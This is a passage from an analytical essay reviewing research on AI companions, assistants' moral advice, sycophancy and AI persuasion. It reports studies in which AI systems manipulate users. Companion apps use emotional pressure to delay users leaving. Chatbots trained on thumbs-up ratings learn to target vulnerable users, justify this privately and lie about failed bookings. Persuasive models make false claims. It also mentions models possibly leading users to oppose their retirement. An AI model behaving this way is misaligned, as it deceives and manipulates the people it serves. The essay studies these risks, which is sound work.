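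This looks like a small-scale case of wanting without liking, but the effect lasted only a minute or two. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers had told them to, so some may have had no strong wish to leave. A person who stays another minute out of curiosity hasn't become dependent. The more serious worry is what happens to people if this effect occurs every night for a year, which nobody has tested.

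Users' complaints may not solve the problem. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would respond to the app. The needy and controlling replies made them much more likely to say they would stop using it. Replies hinting that the app had more to say did not, even though readers rated them as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that responded only to lost customers would have reason to drop the needy and controlling replies and keep the hints, which work best. China's ban on prolonging conversations would cover both tactics.

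### When the company changes the companion

Strong attachment to an AI companion is easiest to see when the user loses the companion. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Roughly half of its users had a romantic relationship with their companion, and many found that it now answered their advances with "let's change the subject".

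De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The forums showed no similar shift at the same time in 2022 or after a different update in June 2023. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the share of posts about mental health rose fivefold, from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent. Moderators were worried enough to put up links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March the company let existing users restore their old companions.

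Surveys of Replika users help explain the reaction. In one, 101 users rated their relationship with Replika as closer and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend, though not more so than their relationship with a close family member. In another, 120 users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of a favourite car or brand, but less than the loss of a pet. The researchers recruited them through Replika's online communities, so the results describe enthusiasts better than they describe people who tried the app for a week.

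OpenAI discovered in August 2025 that people could feel the same about a general-purpose assistant. It made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o, and within hours people were protesting online under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The company restored GPT-4o as an option within days. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that in early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would also end outside developers' access to GPT-4o that February.

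Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent came from people who had built their work around it. Many users were angry that nobody had given them a choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical of ChatGPT's users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) draws on more than 57,000 classifiable posts. About 15 per cent concerned people's own experiences with the model, and about 10 per cent concerned users' rights and AI governance.

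Such grief is real, but it doesn't show that anyone's values have gone wrong. People also grieve when a dog dies or a diocese closes their church. The grief does show how much power a company has over someone who loves its product, since Replika altered thousands of relationships in one update to satisfy a regulator. The protesters wanted their attachment to continue and weren't complaining that the companies had caused it, unlike the smokers who wish they had never started.

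*Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who found the protest itself worrying, because a model tuned to people's emotions could lead them to oppose its retirement. The concern has some merit, but it proves less than it seems to, because a good teacher's pupils would also protest if the school dismissed her, and she would also have caused their affection.

### Loneliness and other people

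The best argument for companions is that they comfort people who have nobody else. In an earlier study, De Freitas and colleagues had participants talk to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. They report that such conversations reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Some Replika users have said that it reduced their suicidal thoughts. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that 90 per cent of the student users in one study were lonely, compared with 53 per cent of similar students, and suggests that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. For someone in distress at three in the morning, a chatbot that answers may be far better than the alternative, which is often having nobody to talk to.

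The same work describes a trial that is evidence against the view that AI companions are inherently addictive. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

Evidence over longer periods is less encouraging. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had talked to chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later and shared more about themselves. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship at least partly as companionship rose from 173 to 217. Ruth's progress from business letters to family troubles seems fairly common.

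People who remained heavily engaged with chatbots also had lower well-being, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for time spent with others in person. Heavier users spent less of that time, which was itself associated with lower well-being. This fits the displacement that Kirk and colleagues suspected.

But the associations were small, and nobody assigned participants to use chatbots. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people at the second survey, alongside well-being and current chatbot use, so they can't tell which came first. A man whose friends have moved away may talk to a chatbot because his evenings are empty. The researchers did adjust for well-being at the start, which makes it less likely that unhappy people simply used chatbots more from the beginning. But a divorce or a lost job halfway through the year could still have both lowered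 well-being and increased chatbot use. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also never took the second survey.

The findings on loneliness conflict less than they seem to. A companion can make a lonely evening more bearable without improving a person's life over a year. The studies also covered different people, since Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of British adults, most of whom had no pressing need for company. Whether a companion is good for someone probably depends on what it replaces. Ruth has a sister and a father, and until recently she had a seat on the parish council, so she has more to lose than a student with no one to call.

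### Users who take up a persona's cause

None of these studies follows a person whose priorities changed. The closest evidence is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which draws on her reading of hundreds or more Reddit accounts. She describes people, mostly users of GPT-4o in the spring of 2025, who came to believe that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious being with its own name and personality. Their earlier interests faded from their posts, and they began to publish manifestos with the chatbot, campaign for AI rights, and circulate prompts meant to awaken similar personas in other people's chatbots. Many of the personas shared a quasi-religious fascination with spirals.

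If the accounts are genuine, these people reorganised much of their lives around a cause they encountered through a chatbot. Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user, and thinks most of the cases she found were parasitic. She also says many cases were fairly harmless and that outcomes ranged from preventing suicide to causing it.

The evidence here is anecdotal and weak for this question. Lopez looked for striking cases, and nobody knows how many people had similar conversations and then lost interest. She inferred what had happened to people from their posts, many of which the chatbot had largely written. She also found that heavy drug use, mental illness and an existing interest in mysticism were common among them, so some might have taken up a similar cause without AI.

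Even taken at face value, the stories may not describe a change in values. A commenter on Lopez's post suggested that these users might see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings in a precarious position. On that reading, they have kept their compassion and acquired a mistaken belief about who needs it. Lopez thinks that campaigning for AI rights usually fits something the user already valued. Kirk and colleagues measured a far milder shift in beliefs about consciousness, but it could also lead people to apply an old value to something new. Correcting the belief would then undo the change, unless the person had already built a life around it. Someone who has spent a year defending a companion's rights, and has lost friends over it, may still care about the cause after she stops believing that the companion is sentient.

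Nobody is forced to use an AI companion, and users can leave, although some apps delay them with emotional pressure that bypasses their reasoning. Companies gain from the attachment. Users know they are talking to software, even if its messages sometimes describe feelings and experiences it may not have. Heavy users see less of other people, but it isn't clear that the companion is the cause, and most users have not been harmed in a way that they recognise by their own standards.

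## AI assistants asked for moral verdicts

An AI assistant that answers moral questions might change what someone values even if the person feels no attachment to it. Ruth, for example, has never treated her assistant as a friend, but by spring some of the questions she asked it were moral ones, such as whether she owed it to her father to spend Sundays with him.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors worked elsewhere. They presented the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

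### Beliefs, values and actions

The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might give her the false belief that the forest is only scrubland. It might leave her factual beliefs alone but pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or she might keep her own beliefs and values but, being short of time, send the authorities a comment the assistant wrote that misstates her position.

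Transcripts seldom reveal what a person really values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads a user to false beliefs, value judgments that are not their own, or actions against their values. They compare it to the power of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about her health. That power creates a risk even if the doctor never misuses it, so a high rating for potential doesn't mean anyone was harmed.

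They rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe, and invented examples of each level. For value judgments, a conversation rates "none" if a user is torn about confronting a friend and the assistant asks what matters to her in the friendship. It rates "mild" if someone asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to a person after three dates, and the assistant says it was disrespectful. One confident answer about a major decision can be enough for "moderate", as when a student wants to study art and the assistant tells him his parents are right about engineering. A "severe" conversation might include a user asking more than forty times whether she is a good person, or saying she trusts the assistant's judgment above her own on her divorce, children and money.

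If a user complains that a colleague is selfish, the rating rises when the assistant itself judges the colleague. It doesn't rise when the assistant only sympathizes, for example by saying her frustration is understandable, because the judgment of the colleague is still the user's own.

### How the researchers rated the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations for them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as requests for help with code. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233. AI models then grouped similar conversations and summarized each group.

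The researchers compared Opus's ratings with those of one person, who rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The ratings matched exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level of each other 96 per cent of the time. Coming within one level is fairly easy on a four-level scale, where "mild" is within one level of every rating except "severe". In a separate check, the small model discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

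Anthropic gives approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations. But many people use Claude for programming, where the risk is close to zero. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of problem. The researchers calculate that, even at the 0.076 per cent rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The same arithmetic gives roughly 48,000 with severe potential to distort value judgments.

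All of these figures come from one assistant in one week. The researchers expect the rates to vary a lot between companies, because assistants behave differently and attract different people, and they published their instructions to the rating models so that others could make the comparison. In 2025, Phang and colleagues used a similar method on ChatGPT, but to study users' emotional well-being. Anthropic believes that any widely used assistant will show similar patterns. This is plausible, but data from Claude alone cannot establish it.

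### People asked to be told

In the 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgments, the assistant most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of a quarrel. It also often told users what to do or said that someone had acted rightly or wrongly. Almost all the users had asked for such verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong?", and they rarely argued with the answers.

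One group of conversations was about family duty. Users asked whether they were selfish or still owed a relative anything, and the assistant told them they had done the right thing and didn't "owe them anything". Many then made major decisions about confronting relatives or cutting off contact. (The quotations are a model's paraphrases, again for privacy.) Ruth's question about her father's Sundays is similar, although her assistant asks more questions than Claude apparently did in these conversations.

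Anthropic concludes that the users were not being passively manipulated and were "voluntarily ceding" their judgment. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers defined this kind of potential largely by whether users hand over their moral judgments, so conversations in which nobody asked for a verdict were unlikely to rate highly. An assistant could mention the same priority in a hundred answers on other topics and get a low rating each time. Ruth asked about her father, but her assistant also brings up her right to look after herself when she asks about something else.

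### A test that waits for regret

The researchers also looked for evidence that distortion had actually happened, which they call "actualized" distortion. They found it for beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations. These users had come to believe conspiracy theories and other false claims that the assistant endorsed, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most still believed the claims. In another 0.018 per cent, the assistant had distorted the user's actions. Typically, people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

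The study found no actualized distortion of value judgments in its sample. This result follows largely from how the study defined the category, so it offers limited reassurance about Ruth.

A conversation counted as distorting a user's beliefs if the user clearly adopted a false belief, whether or not she regretted it. It counted as distorting her value judgments only if she took on a value from the assistant and later regretted or disowned it because of the assistant's influence. If she had thought about the new view and felt that it was truly hers, the change counted as moral learning. The rating model's instructions list "clarity or relief" about a new perspective as a sign of legitimate development.

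Ruth says that she sees her life more clearly, so the method would absolve her assistant. It would also absolve an assistant that had spent the year deliberately wearing down her sense of duty, if she was pleased at the end. The method assumes that a change is legitimate if the user endorses it, so it can't detect the kind of change at issue in her case.

The researchers chose this rule because they think people have to discover their values for themselves, and because without it someone would have had to decide which values Claude's users ought to hold. A rating model can check a claim about vaccines against the evidence, but it has nothing comparable to check Ruth's priorities against. Wei Dai's critic raised this problem in 2018, and the researchers dealt with it by deferring to the user's own later verdict.

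The researchers would often have missed even regret, because they counted it only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. A woman who realises in October that an assistant talked her into something in March is unlikely to reopen the old chat to complain. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, whereas value drift happens over many. And they never confirmed that their test for distorted values works. They refined their tests for distorted beliefs and actions on a handful of real examples, but they couldn't find any for values.

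The finding of zero is therefore very weak evidence that assistants leave people's values intact. Sharma and colleagues make much the same point, and note that people can "lose themselves" in a relationship and recognise it only years later. Smokers can also take years to regret smoking, but researchers have surveyed older smokers, and nobody has yet followed people like Ruth for that long. But critics of AI can't count cases that nobody has found.

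The closest thing to a positive finding comes from a group of conversations about spending, drinking, dating and similar choices. According to a summary written by a model, users often adopted the assistant's moral language and the commitments it prescribed "as their own standards". That would be a change in values if it lasted, but the summary covers only what people said during a conversation, and they may not have kept those standards afterwards. The researchers also noticed that such summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts.

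### What users thought of the advice

To learn how users felt about these conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80 per cent of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential, whether the risk was to beliefs, values or actions.

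Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which the assistant had actually distorted their beliefs, because they had noticed nothing wrong. Ratings were well below average when it had actually distorted their value judgments or actions. But the researchers counted a case involving values or actions only if the user expressed regret or something close to it, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give a thumbs up. The low ratings are therefore evidence that people dislike an influence they regret, not that they can tell when an assistant has led them away from their values and rate it down. The ratings for distorted value judgments probably also rest on very few conversations, since the researchers found it hard to locate an example.

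The above-average ratings for potential are more informative, and the researchers saw the same pattern across all the topics they examined. But they don't know how the same people would have rated a reply that left the judgment to them. People also tend to rate conversations that stand out, so those who gave ratings may not be typical. We would expect immediate approval whether the assistant had flattered its users or given them good advice, so if Ruth gave her assistant a thumbs up in March, we can conclude only that she liked the answer.

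The proportion of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially after May 2025. The researchers can't say why. New versions of Claude came out around then, but people may also have become more willing to discuss private troubles with it. Users may also have complained less about simple errors as the models improved, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of those they rated.

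### Training on approval

These ratings matter even if we can learn little about Ruth from them, because companies can use them for training. A company first trains a language model on a huge amount of text, then adjusts it using people's judgments of its replies. Often the company trains another model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people will like, and rewards the assistant for replies that score highly. If people slightly prefer being told "you were right" to being asked how their sister sees it, training will make "you were right" more common, even if nobody at the company wants that result.

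Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how far this process could go in a simulation. They had small, safety-trained language models chat with users simulated by another language model, who gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbots on these ratings. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and approved when it encouraged them to give in. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds of training. In another setting, a chatbot learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme.

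The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy chatbot's users easy to exploit in this way, and had the rest reward sensible advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the vulnerable users from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful wishes, while treating almost everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language stayed the same. When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning privately, it nearly always justified its behaviour by appealing to the user's well-being.

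Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. For example, a booking assistant trained without this filter learned to lie about failed bookings, while one trained with it learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

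The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that training on approval can produce manipulation aimed at particular people without anyone intending it, and that a company might not notice this from average test scores. It can't show how often real users reward bad advice, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward it. No people took part, so the experiment didn't change anyone's values.

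A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would push Claude towards taking over users' judgment. They wrote 360 conversations designed to lead an assistant to do this and generated 32 replies to each. They then used the preference model to select the highest-rated reply from larger and larger batches. If the model favoured replies that took over the user's judgment, it should have selected them more often as the batches grew, but their share hardly changed. So this preference model wasn't making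 the problem much worse, but it wasn't correcting it either. All the replies came from a fully trained version of Claude, so the test can't show how much earlier training had contributed to the problem.

### Advice that leaves out the other person

Researchers call an AI system sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models but has not disappeared, and doubts that removing it would be enough. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how sycophancy affects people in conflict with someone else. Some participants got advice from a sycophantic model and others from a model less ready to take their side.

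People who got the sycophantic advice were less willing to repair the conflict. Yet they rated the advice as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. The effect appeared in a broad range of people, so it doesn't seem to depend on being lonely or naive about technology.

They also looked for an explanation in the replies. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so it only suggests a cause. But a user would find this kind of influence hard to notice, because every sentence in such a reply could be true and reasonable, and the user would have to spot what was missing. If Ruth's assistant talked for months about her need for rest and seldom asked what Sundays meant to her father, she might come to care less about family duty without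 ever hearing an argument against it.

Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do about a particular quarrel. Someone can refuse to apologise to her sister this week and still value her family as much as before. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that a year of such advice would change how much she values her family.

### The case for taking advice

People have long asked priests, grandmothers, newspaper columnists and friends who have been through a divorce what to do, and they are often wise to follow the advice. Someone in the middle of a crisis may judge worse than a calm outsider. A person who knows that she always takes the blame has good reason to ask whether she was at fault, and to believe the answer when it is no.

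Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They say that deference is not in itself disempowering, and that a patient may properly treat a doctor as an authority. But their ratings don't always allow for such deference. In one of their test conversations, a man has a report due at five and hasn't eaten by one o'clock. He asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Both replies they reprint tell him to eat something and then go back to the report. One gives only those instructions, and the researchers' method classes it as supporting disempowerment. The method classes the other as acceptable because it adds that he knows his own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The preference model gave the plain instructions a much higher score, and most people in his position would probably prefer them.

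The researchers concede that their method sometimes treated replies with identical advice as different only because one included a phrase such as "but you know best". Such a phrase can be mere courtesy, and Ruth's assistant could end every message with it and still influence her just as much.

The ratings also depend little on whether a moral verdict is correct. An assistant that tells a woman her husband's behaviour is abusive may be repeating her own unfair account of an ordinary quarrel, or it may be the first to tell her a truth she badly needs to hear. Readers usually can't tell which from the transcript. Not everyone shares the researchers' view that each person must discover their own values. Many religious people think a good life includes accepting moral guidance from someone wiser, and they would see nothing inauthentic in a value learned that way. People with different moral theories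 therefore won't all agree that handing over one's moral judgment is a fault, so these conversations can't serve as an agreed case of corrupted values.

The argument from ordinary advice is strongest when the assistant resembles a good adviser. A friend of Ruth's would probably know her father, might remember that she had enjoyed those Sundays, and would see how things turned out. The assistant has only Ruth's side of the story. A friend can also risk annoying her, while training on approval tends to make an assistant avoid annoying answers. It is also unclear whether people benefit much from what assistants tell them. In a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues in 2025, people readily followed an AI system's personal advice, but it did not improve their well-being in the longer term. That may be equally true of advice from friends, and it doesn't make asking foolish, but it makes an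 assistant's influence harder to defend by pointing to its benefits.

Users choose to ask an assistant for moral verdicts, and they can ignore the answers or stop asking. The assistant usually gives reasons, but its advice can leave out other people's points of view, and users can't see how training on approval may have shaped it. The company also gains when users return. Some users regret messages they sent on an assistant's advice, but there is no good evidence yet on whether such advice has lasting effects on users' values or harms users by the standards they held before.

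## Persuasion by AI and its effect on attitudes

Persuasion experiments can show what people would have thought without talking to an AI system, which transcripts of moral advice can't. Researchers randomly assign some participants to talk to a system that argues for a position, then compare their views with those of the other participants. Most of these experiments measure attitudes, meaning favourable or unfavourable judgments of particular things, such as a tax or a candidate. People can reverse an attitude without changing any value. For example, a woman who cares about patients may support a hospital merger, then oppose it after learning how far ambulances would have to drive.

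### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Participants discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

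Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. The instruction simply to be persuasive worked better than moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, which relies on asking people about their own experiences and listening to them. The more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded, by about 0.3 points per claim.

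Personalizing the messages to each person helped much less. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included facts such as age, gender and political party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point.

Training for persuasion mattered more. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most, then had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least twelve candidate replies. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

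Models were often less accurate when they were more persuasive. Across all the experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. But when the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

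### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion on ten British policy questions, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

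| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, researched them for about eight paid hours and could win £1,000. The researchers later let 43 of them study the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Those 43 debaters improved by only a point, which could have been chance.

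AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their length and speed. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while AI without these limits wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits, AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage therefore seems to have come from how much it wrote rather than from special insight into people.

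The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with people who had discussed something else, those who talked to Claude gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

Most of these effects wore off. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In their later study, AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to Claude about Save the Children were no more generous than anyone else when they received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

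So a single conversation can shift an opinion for months, but only slightly. Nobody in these experiments talked to the AI every day, as Ruth does, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain or add to the effect. The models were also instructed to persuade. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people discussed controversial topics with standard or personalized chatbots, or read fixed statements, and their opinions barely shifted.

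### Being moved by true information

It is reasonable to change one's mind after learning relevant facts. If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, it may leave people better informed, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that ordinary political campaigning is also often selective or misleading, so the fair comparison is with what people would otherwise have heard.

Accuracy made little difference to how much people's attitudes changed. The number of claims in a conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants whose persuaders made more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect them of making things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. Other researchers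 have used AI both to talk people out of conspiracy theories and to talk people into them.

If a person believes a true claim from an AI but would have believed a false one just as readily, she was lucky that her source was accurate. That doesn't make her unreasonable, since patients can't check most of what doctors tell them either. But patients can rely on a medical profession that trains doctors and can bar them from practicing. The accuracy of what an AI tells people depends largely on whoever builds the system and writes its instructions.

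True claims can also mislead by selection. The models in these experiments argued for only one side, like a barrister with no opponent. The speed of the messages might also have left people less time to think of objections. If so, AI's effects should probably have faded faster than those of the human persuaders, because opinions people adopt with little thought tend not to last. They didn't, so the evidence doesn't show that AI persuaded people simply by giving them too little time to think.

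True information also justifies a change in attitude more easily than a change in values. New facts about ambulances can justify a new view of a hospital merger because the woman's concern for patients stays the same. It's harder to say which facts would justify Ruth in ranking her own peace of mind above her duty to her father. She might have learned that exhaustion was damaging her health, but then she would be applying an old value to new information.

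### Influence through the user's own writing

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, studied influence that is harder to notice than open debate. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model, which suggested how their text might continue. Instructions the writers couldn't see made the assistant favour one side. Writers could accept its suggestions, ignore them or ask for others.

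People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it was good for society, and an assistant that opposed social media had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Both assistants had a small effect on survey answers, shifting them by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Even people who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences leaned towards the assistant's view, so laziness explains only part of the change in the writing.

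Only 10 per cent of the writers thought the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with them, and only 30 per cent did even when it disagreed. Most did not think it had affected their argument. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) quotes one of the researchers, Mor Naaman, on how this feels to the writer: "I'm expressing my own thoughts with some aid."

The researchers had not asked for participants' opinions beforehand, so they asked at the end what participants had thought before starting. Those answers also leaned slightly towards the assistant's side, so the assistant may have affected what people remembered believing as well as what they believed. That would matter in Ruth's case, because her account of what she valued last January is part of the evidence about whether she has changed.

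Naaman and others have since repeated the experiment on more serious subjects, including the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* covers two experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, mostly without their realising. Using the assistant influenced people more than reading the same suggestions as plain text. This supports Jakesch and colleagues' suggestion that people partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing.

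The same habit can mislead readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes studies in which 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without AI help, and 11,091 others judged the paragraphs without knowing which were which. As the title indicates, AI help distorted readers' impressions of the writers' opinions. Ruth has asked her assistant how to answer her sister, and if it also drafted the answers, her sister may be overestimating how much Ruth has changed.

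### Whether a warning helps

In the experiments with 2,582 people, warning participants about the assistant's bias before or after they wrote made no difference. "Nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American. Noticing the bias unprompted may not help either. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* describes an experiment in which about half the people who talked to a politically biased chatbot recognised the bias. Their opinions shifted as much as those of the people who didn't, although people who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

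However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation with a persuasive chatbot gave people some protection. The co-writing results may differ because someone who expects a chatbot to argue with her can look for weak points in the argument, while a suggested half-sentence gives her little to argue with.

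In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against people's misconceptions about economics, defending the view that most academic economists hold. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A warning that makes people resist persuasion can therefore also make them keep mistaken beliefs.

### Experiments that come closer to values

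The experiments so far measured opinions on particular issues. A few recent ones have tried to measure moral judgment or values.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that argued for leniency on those they had judged harshly and strictness on those they had judged mildly. The harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and the mild ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes were still present two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that had made only neutral conversation.

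The title implies more than that. Participants rated the same few acts each time, so the results don't show that they adopted a new standard that they would apply to other acts. Their views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

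A tendency to put moral rules before results, or the reverse, is closer to a value because it applies to many kinds of decision. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another from overall well-being, and had 124 people talk through 20 dilemmas with one or the other. Two weeks later, each group still leaned more towards its chatbot's way of judging than it had at the start, though the gap between the groups had shrunk from nearly a full standard deviation to between a half and three-quarters of one. Participants were judging the same dilemmas they had discussed, so some may simply have remembered the arguments. In a second experiment, the shift carried over to people's views on social policies, which is better evidence of a general change.

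Both sets of chatbots were advocates, but *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested something more like Ruth's assistant and measured values directly. It used a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The values fall into four groups: openness to change (O), self-enhancement (E), conservation (C) and self-transcendence (T). Self-enhancement includes achievement and power, and self-transcendence includes care for other people. The questionnaire describes people who hold various values and asks respondents to rate how similar they are to each person, from 1 to 6.

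Someone who answers 5 to everything has the same priorities as someone who answers 3 to everything. The researchers therefore subtracted each person's average answer from their scores, and then calculated

personal focus minus social focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (5C + 5T)/10.

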